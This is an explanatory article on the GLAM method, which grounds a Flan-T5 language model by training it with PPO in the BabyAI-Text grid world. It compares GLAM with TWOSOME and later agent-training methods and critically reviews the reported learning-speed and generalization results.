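# Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues on grounding language models through online reinforcement learning (GLAM)

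## What grounding means here, and the text world used to study it

GLAM (short for Grounded LAnguage Models) is a method for training a language model by having it act in a simulated world and learn from what happens there. Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, presented at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. In their text world, the model reads a description of a small room and a goal, such as going to the green ball, and picks one of six commands. It earns a reward if it reaches the goal, and a learning algorithm uses the rewards to update the model. Most of the experiments used Flan-T5, an open Google model, in a 780-million-parameter version that was small even in 2023.

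Thomas Carta and Clément Romac contributed equally to the work as doctoral students. The other four authors are their supervisors: Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, Sylvain Lamprier, Olivier Sigaud and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer. Oudeyer has headed the Flowers team at Inria, the French national institute for computing research, since 2008. In his online *Short Bio*, he places himself in "developmental AI", which borrows from the study of how children learn. He is known for curiosity-driven robots, which seek out situations where their predictions or control are improving. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems (2026)* presents his research on curiosity as a model of something that has to come before language, because a learner that cannot explore its world has little to ground its words in.

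Oudeyer's view of meaning explains why a curiosity researcher would take up language models. In a 2021 interview with Manfred Eppe, *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche*, he said that many meanings are relations between the actions a body can perform and their effects. On that view, a system that only reads is missing one side of the relation. By 2024 he was applying the idea directly to language models. The abstract of his 2024 talk, *Autotelic Agents that Use and Ground Large Language Models*, proposes that agents which choose their own goals can use language models to learn faster, and can ground those models on the dynamics of their environment.

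### Predicting text and learning from action

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It generates text by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the passage and repeating. Its knowledge is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

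In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy sets the probability of each action based on the goal and what the agent observes. Learning means changing the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. In *online* RL, the agent produces its own training data by acting as it learns. The results change the policy, and the new policy leads the agent into situations the old one might never have reached. Behavioral cloning, the usual alternative, trains a policy to imitate a stored record of actions, with no interaction during learning.

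In Carta and colleagues' formulation, the agent cannot see the full state s of the world. It receives a text description o = O(s) and a goal g, also in text. When it chooses an action a, a transition function T(s, a) determines the next state and a function R(s, a, g) determines the reward. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ. It isn't given T or R, so it has to learn by acting. In GLAM the language model is the policy, and the probabilities it gives to the words of each command determine how likely the agent is to choose that command.

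Carta and colleagues give three reasons why a language model needs grounding even after training on so much text. First, next-word training rewards predicting text, so it contains no direct incentive to solve problems in an environment. Second, the model cannot intervene. It can learn from text that keys open doors, but it cannot try one key and then another to see which works, and a learner needs such interventions to distinguish causation from correlation. Third, it never learns from data that its own actions produced, including its mistakes. They cite SayCan, a 2022 Google robotics system, as a case where this gap caused practical problems. SayCan's language model proposed steps for a robot but did not learn from what the robot then did, so the system needed a separate function to re-rank the proposals by feasibility.

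These reasons apply to models that learn from text alone, and they are slightly out of date. In his doctoral thesis, *Grounding LLMs as Autotelic Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Romac (2026) notes the growing body of work that uses RL to train language models to reason, often while they run programs or use tools. Such models learn from the consequences of their actions, at least in the settings where they train.

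### Three senses of grounding

Carta and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "grounding" in the literature. *Direct grounding* links elementary words to patterns in perception, for instance "ball" to the look of a ball. Models that learn from captioned images do this. *Grounding transfer* links abstract words to elementary ones, often using statistics about which words appear in similar contexts.

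GLAM aims to give a language model *functional grounding*, which means fitting its internal handling of words to the dynamics of a particular environment so that it can predict and control what happens there and reach goals. A model could correctly label every ball in a set of photographs and still lack this grounding. In the text world Carta and colleagues use, an object "1 step forward" is already within reach, so an agent that responds by walking forward has misunderstood what the phrase means for picking the object up.

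Romac's thesis connects this to a distinction from cognitive science between *formal* competence, the mastery of linguistic patterns, and *functional* competence, the ability to use language to get things done. He also makes the stronger claim that functional grounding requires exploration, although static data may be enough for direct grounding and grounding transfer. Whether exploration is required is an empirical question, and the comparison with behavioral cloning in the GLAM experiments bears on it.

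### The objection to a world made of text

A GLAM agent reads sentences and answers with phrases, but it never sees or lifts a ball. There is an old objection to calling this grounding. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more characters. Harnad asked how symbols could get their meaning from something other than more symbols, and his answer relied on perception and bodily action. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller cautioned that language models' seemingly impressive abilities may mislead, because people readily attribute understanding to machines. In a text world, "You see a red box" is also a string of characters, so an agent that copes with it may simply be good with strings.

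In *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) still maintains that language models "completely lack sensorimotor grounding". He also doesn't think adding a few physical skills would be enough. In *Can Toy Robotic Capacities Make Top-Down Meet Bottom-Up?*, a comment on a video of a talking robot, he calls the robot "still ungrounded" and says it will stay so until it can do what the video shows with anything it can talk about.

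Carta and colleagues reply that functional grounding is always relative to an environment, which may be the physical world of humans or an abstract one inside a computer, with its own physics. This reply has some merit, because the sentences of their text world describe an underlying grid with objects at definite positions, and the command "go forward" succeeds or fails according to that grid, whatever the model expected. The reader of Harnad's dictionary gets no such feedback. Romac accordingly counts an agent as embodied if it can perceive and act on an external environment in any modality, and he treats the text-only setting as an advantage because it isolates functional grounding from the other kinds. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment (2026)* takes a similar position, arguing more generally that interaction needs an environment with consistent rules and constraints,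 but not a body.

The reply leaves open how far any of this applies beyond the grid. An agent might learn what "box" means for its purposes in a simulated room without learning anything new about real boxes. The agent also never faces the problem of direct grounding, which is linking words to things, because a program looks up the contents of each cell and prints the right noun. Oudeyer said in the 2021 interview that a system without the fundamental properties of a human body would have great difficulty understanding language as humans do, although he declined to say in general whether intelligence needs a body. In his thesis, written after several years of this research, Romac still calls functional grounding in the physical and social world a major challenge.

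It is also unclear whether any test in a text world could show that a language model is grounded. In *The Vector Grounding Problem (2023)*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that the internal states and outputs of language models can in principle be grounded in the world, and arguably already are in some cases. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that training selects language models for linguistic adequacy, so whatever connection they have to the world is borrowed from the human raters who judge them. He concludes that no evaluation in language can distinguish real grounding from sufficiently strong mastery of language.

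The first half of that argument fits GLAM poorly, because GLAM's reward depends on where things are in the grid and no human judges the wording. The second half is harder to answer. Whether the agent reached the ball is a fact about the grid, but a sceptic can say that it got there by drawing good inferences from sentences, which is what linguistic mastery would look like in a text world. Part of this dispute is about what "grounding" should cover. A text world can supply grounding if the term means acting successfully in a given environment, but not if it means a connection between words and the physical things they name, however high the agent's success rate.

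### "Alignment", and the difference from human feedback

Carta and colleagues describe their goal as "alignment", by which they mean a fit between a model's knowledge and its environment, rather than the fit with human values that the term usually refers to in AI safety. *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, from another group with a similar method, also uses the word this way when it attributes failures at simple decision-making to "misalignment" between a model's knowledge and its environments. An agent that is well aligned in this sense is good at reaching the goals it is given, which could be bad ones.

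GLAM differs from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting models to human preferences, in where the reward comes from. In RLHF, people's judgments of model outputs are used to train a second model, the reward model, whose scores are then used to train the language model. GLAM uses the same learning algorithm as most RLHF work, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), but has no reward model. The environment checks whether the agent has completed the task and computes the reward with a fixed formula.

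RLHF and GLAM also differ in how the next state is determined. In RLHF, the state is the text so far and an action adds one token, so the model's own output fully determines the next state. In GLAM, the model issues a command, and the environment determines what happens and what the agent observes next, using rules the model is not given. Carta and colleagues regard both set-ups as special cases of fine-tuning language models with RL.

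### BabyAI-Text

Carta and colleagues built the environment, BabyAI-Text, on BabyAI, an existing grid world for research on agents that follow instructions. Rooms measure 8 by 8 tiles and contain keys, balls, boxes and doors in six colours. A program chooses the objects for each episode and places them and the agent at random. The agent perceives only the 6-by-6 block of tiles in front of it, so objects leave its view as it turns. Its six commands are turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle, which opens doors.

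The original BabyAI encodes this partial view as three matrices of numbers, for the object in each tile, its colour and its state. BabyAI-Text replaces the matrices with sentences built from templates, which might describe a yellow box as "2 steps left and 1 step forward" of the agent. These distances are the main difference from text games such as TextWorld and ScienceWorld, where an agent usually has direct access to everything in a room and there is little spatial navigation. The set of commands was kept small to limit computation, because the language model has to score every command at every step.

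One of the authors' test prompts gives the flavour. The goal is to go to the green ball, and a green ball lies three steps forward, so the right command is "go forward". But the same observation lists two green keys and two grey balls, and an agent that matched only the colour or only the noun could easily head for the wrong thing. In the main experiments each episode takes place in a single room with eight such distractors, objects that are useless for the task. The agent cannot walk through them and has to go around them or move them. The tasks are:

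- **Go to an object**, which is plain navigation.
- **Pick up an object**, which adds the right action at the right distance.
- **Put one object next to another**, which means reaching the first object, picking it up, carrying it to the second and dropping it there.
- **Pick up one object, then go to another.** Some instructions give the steps in order with "then", and others reverse them with "after", so the agent has to understand the sequence.
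- **Unlock a door.** The instruction does not mention a key. The agent has to infer that it needs one of the same colour as the door, find it and use "toggle" at the door.

If the agent completes its task after N steps, out of a maximum of H, it receives

r = 1 − 0.9 × N/H

and on every other step it receives 0. With N = 16 and H = 64, the reward is 1 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.775. During training Carta and colleagues multiply all rewards by 20, which makes this one 15.5. The scaling strengthens the learning signal without changing which behaviour is best. Speed matters, since a success on the very last step earns only 0.1 before scaling, but partial progress earns nothing: an agent that runs out of time one tile short of the ball gets the same zero as one that spent the whole episode spinning in place.

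## How GLAM turns a language model into an agent that learns

At every step of an episode, a program writes a prompt, and the language model scores each of the six commands given that prompt. The agent then picks a command at random, with higher-scoring commands more likely to be picked. PPO updates the model's weights after each batch of steps.

### From a prompt to a command

In one of the test prompts that Carta and colleagues wrote, the agent has to pick up a green box. The prompt consists of:

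- a header listing the six commands
- the goal, "pick up green box"
- an observation, which puts walls two steps ahead and two steps to the left, a yellow ball one step left and one step forward, and the green box "2 steps right"
- the label "Action 0:", where the text breaks off and a command should follow

The correct answer is "turn right", because the agent can only walk in the direction it faces. As the episode goes on, the prompt grows to include the last three observations and the last two actions, so it can include objects that have left the agent's view. Later in the episode, the agent has turned right and gone forward, the box is "1 step forward", and the correct answer is now "pick up". Carta and colleagues did little to refine the prompt template because they expected training to adapt the model to whatever format they chose.

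Flan-T5 could answer by writing text, but GLAM instead computes how probable each command is as a continuation of the prompt. For a prompt p and a command a made of the tokens w₁ to wₙ, that probability is

P(a | p) = P(w₁ | p) × P(w₂ | p, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | p, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The policy π then divides each command's probability by the total for all allowed commands:

π(a | p) = P(a | p) / Σ P(b | p), summed over every allowed command b

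Here is how this works with invented numbers, only three commands and one token per word:

| Command | First word | Second word | Product | Chance that the agent picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turn left | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| turn right | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| go forward | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

The three products add up to 0.20. The other 0.80 of the model's probability lies on text that isn't a command, and the division discards it. This agent would wrongly walk forward 60% of the time, but it would try "turn right" often enough to learn that turning helps.

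In practice, the program adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, then applies a softmax, which exponentiates each sum and divides by the total. The result is the same because exponentiating undoes the logarithm. The formula in both the GLAM paper and its conference version appears to contain a misprint, since the denominator exponentiates the probabilities instead of their logarithms. Taken literally, it would turn the three chances above into roughly 0.006, 0.019 and 0.037, which don't add up to 1. *SAC-GLAM* (Gaven, Romac and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by most of the same team, has the correct formula.

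Carta and colleagues considered two other ways to get a command out of the model. The model could write free text, but then someone has to decide what to do when the text, such as "face the box", matches no command. Or they could attach a new output layer with one output per command. That would take less compute, because one pass through the network would give all six probabilities. But a new layer starts with random weights, and it bypasses the part of the model that already links "right" in the observation to "right" in a command. Scoring uses only operations that the model learned in its original training, and it works unchanged when the list of commands changes. SayCan had already scored actions this way.

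### From a reward to new weights

Suppose the agent draws "turn right". The environment returns a reward of 0, as it does on every step before the goal, so the agent can't judge from the reward alone whether the turn was a good idea. PPO therefore also learns the value of a situation, which is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. To estimate this value, Carta and colleagues add a small network called a value head to Flan-T5's decoder, the part of the model that produces text. The value head outputs a single number V(p) for each prompt p. It starts out random and is trained on the same experience as the policy.

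The change in value from one step to the next gives a first estimate of how good a command was:

δ = r + γ × V(next prompt) − V(current prompt)

Suppose the value head outputs 10 before the turn and 12 after it. With the paper's discount factor γ of 0.99, δ = 0 + 0.99 × 12 − 10 = 1.88, so the turn gets credit although it brought no reward. The *advantage* A, which PPO uses for its update, is this δ plus the δ of later steps, with shrinking weights. In GLAM, each step multiplies the weight by 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. The δ twenty steps later still counts about two thirds as much as the current one, which helps when the only reward comes at the end.

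A positive advantage means that the command turned out better than expected and should become more likely. PPO measures the change with the ratio ρ between the command's new probability and its probability when the agent collected the data. It then maximizes the average of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. GLAM sets ε to 0.2. If training moves "turn right" from 0.30 to 0.42, the ratio is 1.4, but with a positive advantage the objective gives no credit beyond 1.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.36. Past that point this step gives the optimizer no reason to push further. With a negative advantage, the credit for making a command rarer stops at a ratio of 0.8. The clipping is not a hard limit, since updates for other prompts can still carry the probability past it.

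PPO has to limit how far each update moves the policy because it reuses its data. Each update uses 1,280 transitions, each consisting of one step's prompt, command and result. The optimizer goes through them four times in batches of 64, making 80 small adjustments, and each adjustment moves the policy further from the one that produced the data. Carta and colleagues also add a small bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out, so that the agent doesn't stop exploring too early. They took these settings from earlier work on language models and did no further tuning.

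Training adjusts every layer of Flan-T5 as well as the value head. The model doesn't store the rule "turn right when the box is on the right" separately for each box, so a change made for this prompt also affects what the model does with other prompts. Practice with one set of objects could therefore improve behaviour with another, but it could also damage something the model did well before.

### What the scoring costs

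Ordinary RL agents use small networks that process many observations in one pass, which takes little compute. GLAM needs one pass through a large model for every command it considers. Carta and colleagues run 32 copies of the environment in parallel, so with six commands, one step in every copy takes 32 × 6 = 192 scoring passes. The 40 such steps between two updates take 7,680 passes, and a full training run of 1.5 million environment steps, summed across the copies, takes nine million.

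To make this feasible, they wrote Lamorel, a Python library that spreads the scoring over several copies of the language model. The training script sends its prompts and commands to a central server, which divides them among the copies and collects the results. The library divides the computation for the updates in the same way. A main run used eight Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs), two for each of four copies. Speed grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. All the experiments together used 18,880 A100 GPU-hours, equivalent to a little over three months on eight GPUs running continuously. Carta and colleagues say they studied only one environment and rather small models because of the amount of computation required.

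### Longer commands and the TWOSOME method

Multiplying token probabilities tends to give a long command a lower score than a short one, even when the long command is the better choice, because every factor is below 1. For example, a command of two tokens with probability 0.5 each scores 0.25, while a command of five tokens with probability 0.7 each scores only 0.17, although each of its tokens is more probable. Weihao Tan and colleagues pointed this out in 2024 in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, which introduces TWOSOME, a method they developed at the same time as GLAM. The problem hardly matters for GLAM in BabyAI-Text, where all commands are one or two words long.

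The remedy is to divide the logarithm of the score by the command's length, which turns the two scores into 0.5 and 0.7 and reverses their order. Tan and colleagues found it better to count words than tokens. Their model splits "chop" into "ch" and "op", and "op" follows "ch" with a probability of 90 to 99%. Counting "op" as a full unit of length therefore inflates the command's score.

TWOSOME also differs from GLAM in what it trains. It uses LLaMA-7B, which is about nine times as large as GLAM's Flan-T5, but freezes the model's weights and trains only about 4.2 million added weights and a value head. This allowed every experiment to run on a single A100. TWOSOME's commands are high-level actions such as "pick up the tomato", and a program carries out the individual movements.

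Tan and colleagues tested the method in two simulated worlds. In Overcooked, a 7-by-7 kitchen, the agent has to chop vegetables, put them in a bowl and deliver a salad. In VirtualHome, a furnished apartment, it has to either heat a pancake or watch television with milk and chips. An agent carrying both snacks has no free hand to switch on the television. The table gives the final success rates, which are averages over three runs for the methods that involved training.

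| Task | Small PPO agent trained from scratch | LLaMA-7B without training | TWOSOME without length correction | TWOSOME, corrected by tokens | TWOSOME, corrected by words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato salad | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tomato and lettuce salad | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Heating a pancake | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Television and snacks | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

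Tan and colleagues compare the variant without length correction to GLAM, although it uses a different model and different commands. Its two scores of 0.67 come from very few runs, and the reported spread fits two runs that always succeeded and one that always failed. The learning curves are somewhat better evidence, since this variant learned quickly at first and then collapsed suddenly in three of the four tasks.

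Tan and colleagues suggest how such a collapse could start. When the agent holds an unchopped tomato, the useless command "serve the dish" has a 31% chance under the uncorrected scores, against 17% with the correction by words. An agent that often draws this command, and loses reward each time, may learn never to pick up the tomato. Length isn't the only factor in the scores, since the right command is eight tokens long and has the highest probability even without the correction.

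TWOSOME's head start comes partly from Tan and colleagues, who worded the prompts to mention useful objects and named commands that made no sense at the moment "serve nothing" or "chop nothing" to make them improbable. They also helped the small PPO agent, which learned nothing in VirtualHome until they removed the irrelevant commands from its list.

Tan and colleagues also checked whether this training damages a model's general command of language. On three tests of common sense and science questions, the two models trained in VirtualHome scored within 0.01 of the original. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, the original scored 0.33 and the trained models 0.32 and 0.30. They see no significant loss, but the original's MMLU score was already close to the 0.25 that guessing would give, so it had little room to fall. The result also can't be assumed to apply to GLAM, which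 changes all of a model's weights.

Tan and colleagues concede that training a PPO agent from scratch is "far faster and cheaper" than fine-tuning a language model. TWOSOME needed about 80,000 samples to master the harder salad task, while the small PPO agent needed more than 500,000 steps. But each TWOSOME step takes several passes through a seven-billion-parameter model, while the small agent needs only one pass through a tiny network. This kind of sample efficiency is useful where acting is slow or expensive, such as on a physical robot, but it may not be worth the extra computation in a fast simulator.

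### When nobody can list the actions

Scoring only works if someone can list every allowed command beforehand, which is easy for a grid world but impossible for an agent that has to write a computer program or an email. Wen, Wan and colleagues (2024) make this objection to both GLAM and TWOSOME in *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition*. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens already allows more than 10²² five-token sequences. In their method, the model chooses one token at a time and each token gets its own share of the credit. They tested it on data science code as well as on Overcooked and VirtualHome.

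More recent agents generally write their actions as text. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), Feng, Xue and colleagues let the model generate any sequence of tokens up to a maximum length, and they don't use a value head. Instead, the agent attempts the same task several times from the same starting point, and the advantage of each attempt depends on how it compares with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, and success counts as 1 and failure as 0, a common version of the formula gives each success an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Feng and colleagues also compare individual actions the agent took from an identical state in different attempts.

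In *SKILLRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes out its reasoning and then its action, with markers around each so that a program can find the action. In WebShop, a simulated online store, it writes its own search queries, which no fixed list of commands could cover. Training with RL alone raised a seven-billion-parameter model's success rate there from 7.8% to 66.1%. Adding a library of written advice, which a stronger model had distilled from earlier attempts, raised it to 72.7%. One experiment took about 30 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Unlike in GLAM, the model doesn't have to score every command, but it may write up to 1,024 tokens before it acts, while a GLAM command is only one or two words long.

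Free text also lets the model produce invalid actions, a problem Carta and colleagues wanted to avoid. For household tasks, Xia and colleagues' prompt lists the admissible commands, much like GLAM's header, but the model can still write something else, so they penalize invalid actions during training.

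## How fast the model learned and what carried over to new situations

Before training, Flan-T5 reached the goal in 11% of BabyAI-Text test episodes, compared with 15% for an agent that picks commands at random. After 1.5 million steps of GLAM, it succeeded in 89%. Carta and colleagues wanted to know how much of this improvement depended on the model's earlier training on text, whether it extended to unfamiliar words and tasks, and whether imitation would have worked as well.

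### Learning speed

In the main experiment, Carta and colleagues compared GFlan-T5, which is Flan-T5 trained with GLAM, with three other agents. Every agent trained on the same mix of tasks, and a program picked one at random for each episode. GFlan-T5 reached a success rate of 0.8 after 250,000 steps (about 195 PPO updates) and 0.9 after roughly 600,000. These success rates are averages over four training runs with different random seeds.

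One comparison agent has the same architecture but lacks most of the pretraining. It keeps the pretrained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, and starts with random values for all other weights. Its score was still below 0.2 after 1.5 million steps, and its final test score of 0.17 is about what random play gets.

DRRN (Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network), a more conventional choice, is a network of about one million parameters that researchers often use for text games. It reads the same descriptions as GFlan-T5 but has no pretraining. In ScienceWorld it had outperformed much larger language models trained by imitation, so it was a serious competitor. In BabyAI-Text it too stayed below 0.2 and ended at 0.14.

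The third agent, Symbolic-PPO, receives BabyAI's original matrices of numbers instead of descriptions of the room, so its result indicates how hard the tasks are without reading. It almost reached 0.4. In a much simpler test, where the only object in the room was a red ball, it also learned faster than DRRN. Carta and colleagues conclude that sentences are harder to learn from than matrices for an agent without any knowledge of language. The two agents' different learning algorithms could also have affected the comparison, but DRRN's should have been more sample-efficient.

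GFlan-T5 therefore learned faster from sentences than Symbolic-PPO did from an easier input. But this comparison is based on steps in the environment, not computation, and GFlan-T5 has nearly 800 times as many parameters as DRRN or Symbolic-PPO.

### What the average hides

The average of 0.9 overstates how much of the mix the agent can do. Carta and colleagues explain in the current version of the paper, last revised in October 2024, that easy tasks weigh more in the average. The final test scores are consistent with this. Of the five kinds of task in the mix, GFlan-T5 scored only 0.23 on the kind with two steps in a set order. If all five counted equally, perfect scores on the other four would give an overall score of (4 + 0.23) / 5, or about 0.85, but the reported score is 0.89.

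GFlan-T5 mastered going to an object and picking one up, and it improved at putting one object next to another. It never learned to unlock doors reliably. Carta and colleagues tracked the probabilities the model gave to commands on eleven fixed prompts throughout training, and on the door prompts it did not learn to connect the door with a key. The reward probably contributed to this failure, because picking up the right key earns nothing by itself.

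On the two-step tasks, the final success rate was 0.22 for instructions with "then" and 0.17 for those with "after", up from 0.12 and 0.13 before training, so training helped little with "after". Carta and colleagues suggest that "then" is easier because the instruction mentions the steps in the order the agent has to carry them out. The gap between 0.22 and 0.17 is too small to establish this, but two of the fixed prompts support it. Both describe the same room, with a blue ball to the left and a red box to the right, and the agent has to pick up the ball before going to the box. The model learned to turn left when the goal used "then", but ended up preferring the wrong direction when the goal used "after" and mentioned the box first.

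In another prompt, which concerns distance, the agent is carrying a ball that it has to put next to a box "2 steps forward". The right command is "drop", which leaves the ball on the free tile in between. At the end of training, the model still gave "go forward" almost the same probability as "drop".

### Which ingredients mattered

The agent with random weights also differs from GFlan-T5 in its output layer, which is new and has one output per command. Carta and colleagues used this layer because scoring the words of the commands failed completely when the weights were random. To separate the effects of the two differences, they trained several variants on the "Go to" task alone, with two seeds each. A fully pretrained Flan-T5 with the new output layer learned, but it took about 250,000 steps to overtake the networks without pretraining. By that point in the main experiment, GFlan-T5 had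 reached a success rate of 0.8 on the full mix of tasks.

Pretraining helped most when the agent could use the model's original output layer. Carta and colleagues suspect that the last layers of Flan-T5 encode information in a form suited to choosing among some 32,000 tokens, and that a new layer with six outputs must first be trained to use it. Pretrained word embeddings alone made little difference. With the new output layer, a network that had them showed a learning curve similar to that of a network with entirely random weights.

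Larger models also learned faster. On "Go to", where random play succeeds 30% of the time, the 80-million-parameter Flan-T5 levelled off at a success rate of about 0.5 after 150,000 steps, while the 780-million and 3-billion-parameter versions both passed 0.5 within 25,000. Carta and colleagues relate this to "emergent" abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Testing three sizes with two seeds each can't show whether the ability appears suddenly or grows gradually between 80 and 780 million parameters.

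Two further experiments made the task more cluttered. In the first, the agent could choose among three, six or nine commands, of which only the two turns and "go forward" were useful. The largest set included "sleep", "do nothing" and "think". Carta and colleagues measured sample efficiency as the average success rate over the whole of training:

SE = (1/T) × Σ SRₜ, summed over the T steps of training

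where SRₜ is the success rate at step t. An agent that learns early scores higher on this measure than one that reaches the same level late. The extra commands had no effect on GFlan-T5's score, while the other agents' scores fell.

Carta and colleagues infer that the language model quickly discards useless commands. The evidence for this is weaker in the revised version of the paper than in the conference version. In the conference version, GFlan-T5 has almost no lead over the next-best agent after 50,000 steps with three commands, and a lead of 0.35 with nine. In the revised version, the leads are 0.22 and 0.32, so GFlan-T5 was well ahead even with no useless commands to discard. The fixed prompts provide some separate support, since only the navigation commands had a high probability for the "Go to" task from the start.

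The second experiment varied the number of distractors. Going from 4 to 16 reduced Symbolic-PPO's success rate by 38% and GFlan-T5's by 14%.

The most informative variation swapped two commands, so that "turn left" made the agent turn right and "turn right" made it turn left. GFlan-T5 did worse at the very beginning, as one would expect from a model that knows English, but then learned about as fast as in the normal world. Its head start therefore can't depend much on knowing left from right, and a modest amount of experience was enough to override the words' ordinary meaning. This fits the idea of functional grounding well, because the model could only have learned what "turn left" does in this world by acting or from a record of someone else's actions.

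### New words, new tasks and French

To test generalization, Carta and colleagues changed the words or the tasks and ran the trained model without further learning. They ran 1,000 episodes for each of two seeds. All results in the table come from the model trained on the full mix.

| Test | GFlan-T5 | Untrained Flan-T5 | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks, unchanged | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
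| New nouns | 0.87 ± 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Invented nouns and colours | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Synonyms for the commands | 0.12 ± 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| New task: pick up one object, then another | 0.12 ± 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| "Go to", unchanged | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| "Go to", only the commands in French | 0.15 ± 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| "Go to", everything in French | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

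Some of these numbers differ between the paper's main text and its appendix. In both versions, the main text reports a 13% drop with invented words, but the appendix lists scores of 0.89 and 0.88, a drop of about 1%. The main text also lists the untrained model's scores as 0.07 on the new task and 0.01 with synonyms, while the appendix lists 0.02 for both. The table uses the scores from the conference version's appendix, which lists every score with its interval.

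The intervals look more precise than they are. Carta and colleagues call them 99% confidence intervals and calculate them from the spread between runs as

mean ± 2.58 × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation and n the number of seeds. The factor 2.58 is right when there are many runs. With two runs, the usual correction for small samples (Student's t) replaces it with 63.7, which would make most of GFlan-T5's intervals wider than the whole range from 0 to 1. It is more sensible to read them as a record of how far apart the two runs were. The ± 0.12 for synonyms, for instance, means that one run scored about 0.07 and the other about 0.17. The gap between 0.89 and 0.11 is too large for this to matter, but differences of a few hundredths carry little weight.

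Renaming objects had no noticeable effect on the model's performance. In one test keys became chairs and balls became tables, and in another a red key became a "faze dax". Performance also held up with unfamiliar colour words such as "vermillion" and with goal objects that had appeared only as distractors in training, and the model scored 0.87 in both of these tests. Carta and colleagues take the results as support for the hypothesis that the model has grounded words that describe the room's geometry, such as "steps" as a measure of distance.

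That reading is reasonable but limited. The goal and the observation always use the same name, so an agent that doesn't know what a dax is can still match the phrase "faze dax" in both, read that the object is two steps to the left, and go there. It has to use the distances properly, but it never needs to know anything about the object. An object's identity matters most in unlocking a door with a key, which the agent couldn't do under the original names either.

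The tests also don't show whether the grounding extends to other descriptions of the same geometry, because none of them reworded the distances in English. They also kept the same prompt layout. Aissi, Romac, Carta and colleagues (2025) later examined sensitivity to the prompt in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*.

Changing the commands hurt performance far more. The synonym test replaced commands such as "go forward" with "move ahead" and "pick up" with "take", using only pairs that Flan-T5 had judged synonymous. The success rate fell from 0.89 to 0.12. Carta and colleagues attribute the drop, probably rightly, to overfitting on the command vocabulary. Because the untrained model does even worse, they also argue that grounding the original commands improved the grounding of their synonyms.

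I don't think the numbers support that second claim.

Random play scores 0.15 with the synonyms, slightly more than the trained model's 0.12. The untrained model scores only 0.02, probably because it kept choosing the same few unhelpful commands. Training could have raised its score just by making its choices more even, without the model connecting "move ahead" to what it had learned about "go forward".

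When the test was entirely in French, the trained model scored 0.02 and the untrained one 0.03. Carta and colleagues suggest that grounding fails to transfer when too many words change at once. To check this, they kept the descriptions in English and translated only the commands. The trained model's score rose to 0.15, which they take as a sign that trained agents tend to generalize to related words in other languages. But the untrained model's score rose more, from 0.03 to 0.26. GLAM training therefore doesn't explain the improvement, and it made the model worse at the task when the commands were in French.

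In the new task, the agent had to pick up one object and then another. GFlan-T5 scored 0.12, compared with 0.02 for the untrained model and 0.05 for random play, but a difference this small between so few runs is weak evidence. Carta and colleagues point out that the agent hadn't mastered the two-step tasks it was trained on, so it had little to recombine. The low score doesn't show whether an agent that had mastered those tasks could combine them in new ways.

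### Acting against imitating

The last experiment compares GLAM with behavioral cloning on the "Go to" task. Carta and colleagues trained one copy of Flan-T5 with GLAM for 400,000 steps. They trained two other copies to imitate 400,000 recorded transitions each, one using transitions from a scripted bot that always succeeds and the other using transitions from the GLAM-trained model.

| Training | "Go to", unchanged | "Go to", invented words |
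|---|---|---|
| GLAM | 0.82 ± 0.02 | 0.74 ± 0.004 |
| Imitation of the perfect bot | 0.73 ± 0.07 | 0.63 ± 0.08 |
| Imitation of GFlan-T5 | 0.69 ± 0.08 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |

The GLAM score is lower than the 0.99 in the generalization tests because this model had a much shorter training run and trained on only one task.

GLAM has the highest average in both columns. On the unchanged task, its interval doesn't overlap the one for imitating GFlan-T5 and just touches the one for imitating the bot. With invented words, its interval is above the one for imitating the bot but inside the one for imitating GFlan-T5. Because two runs can establish little, these results only suggest that GLAM produces a better agent from the same number of steps.

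Carta and colleagues also say that invented words affect GLAM less than they affect a model trained to imitate the bot. Performance drops by 0.08 for GLAM and 0.10 for the imitating model, which is too close to show a difference. The model that imitated GFlan-T5 didn't drop at all, so the results don't show that learning by acting makes an agent more robust to new words.

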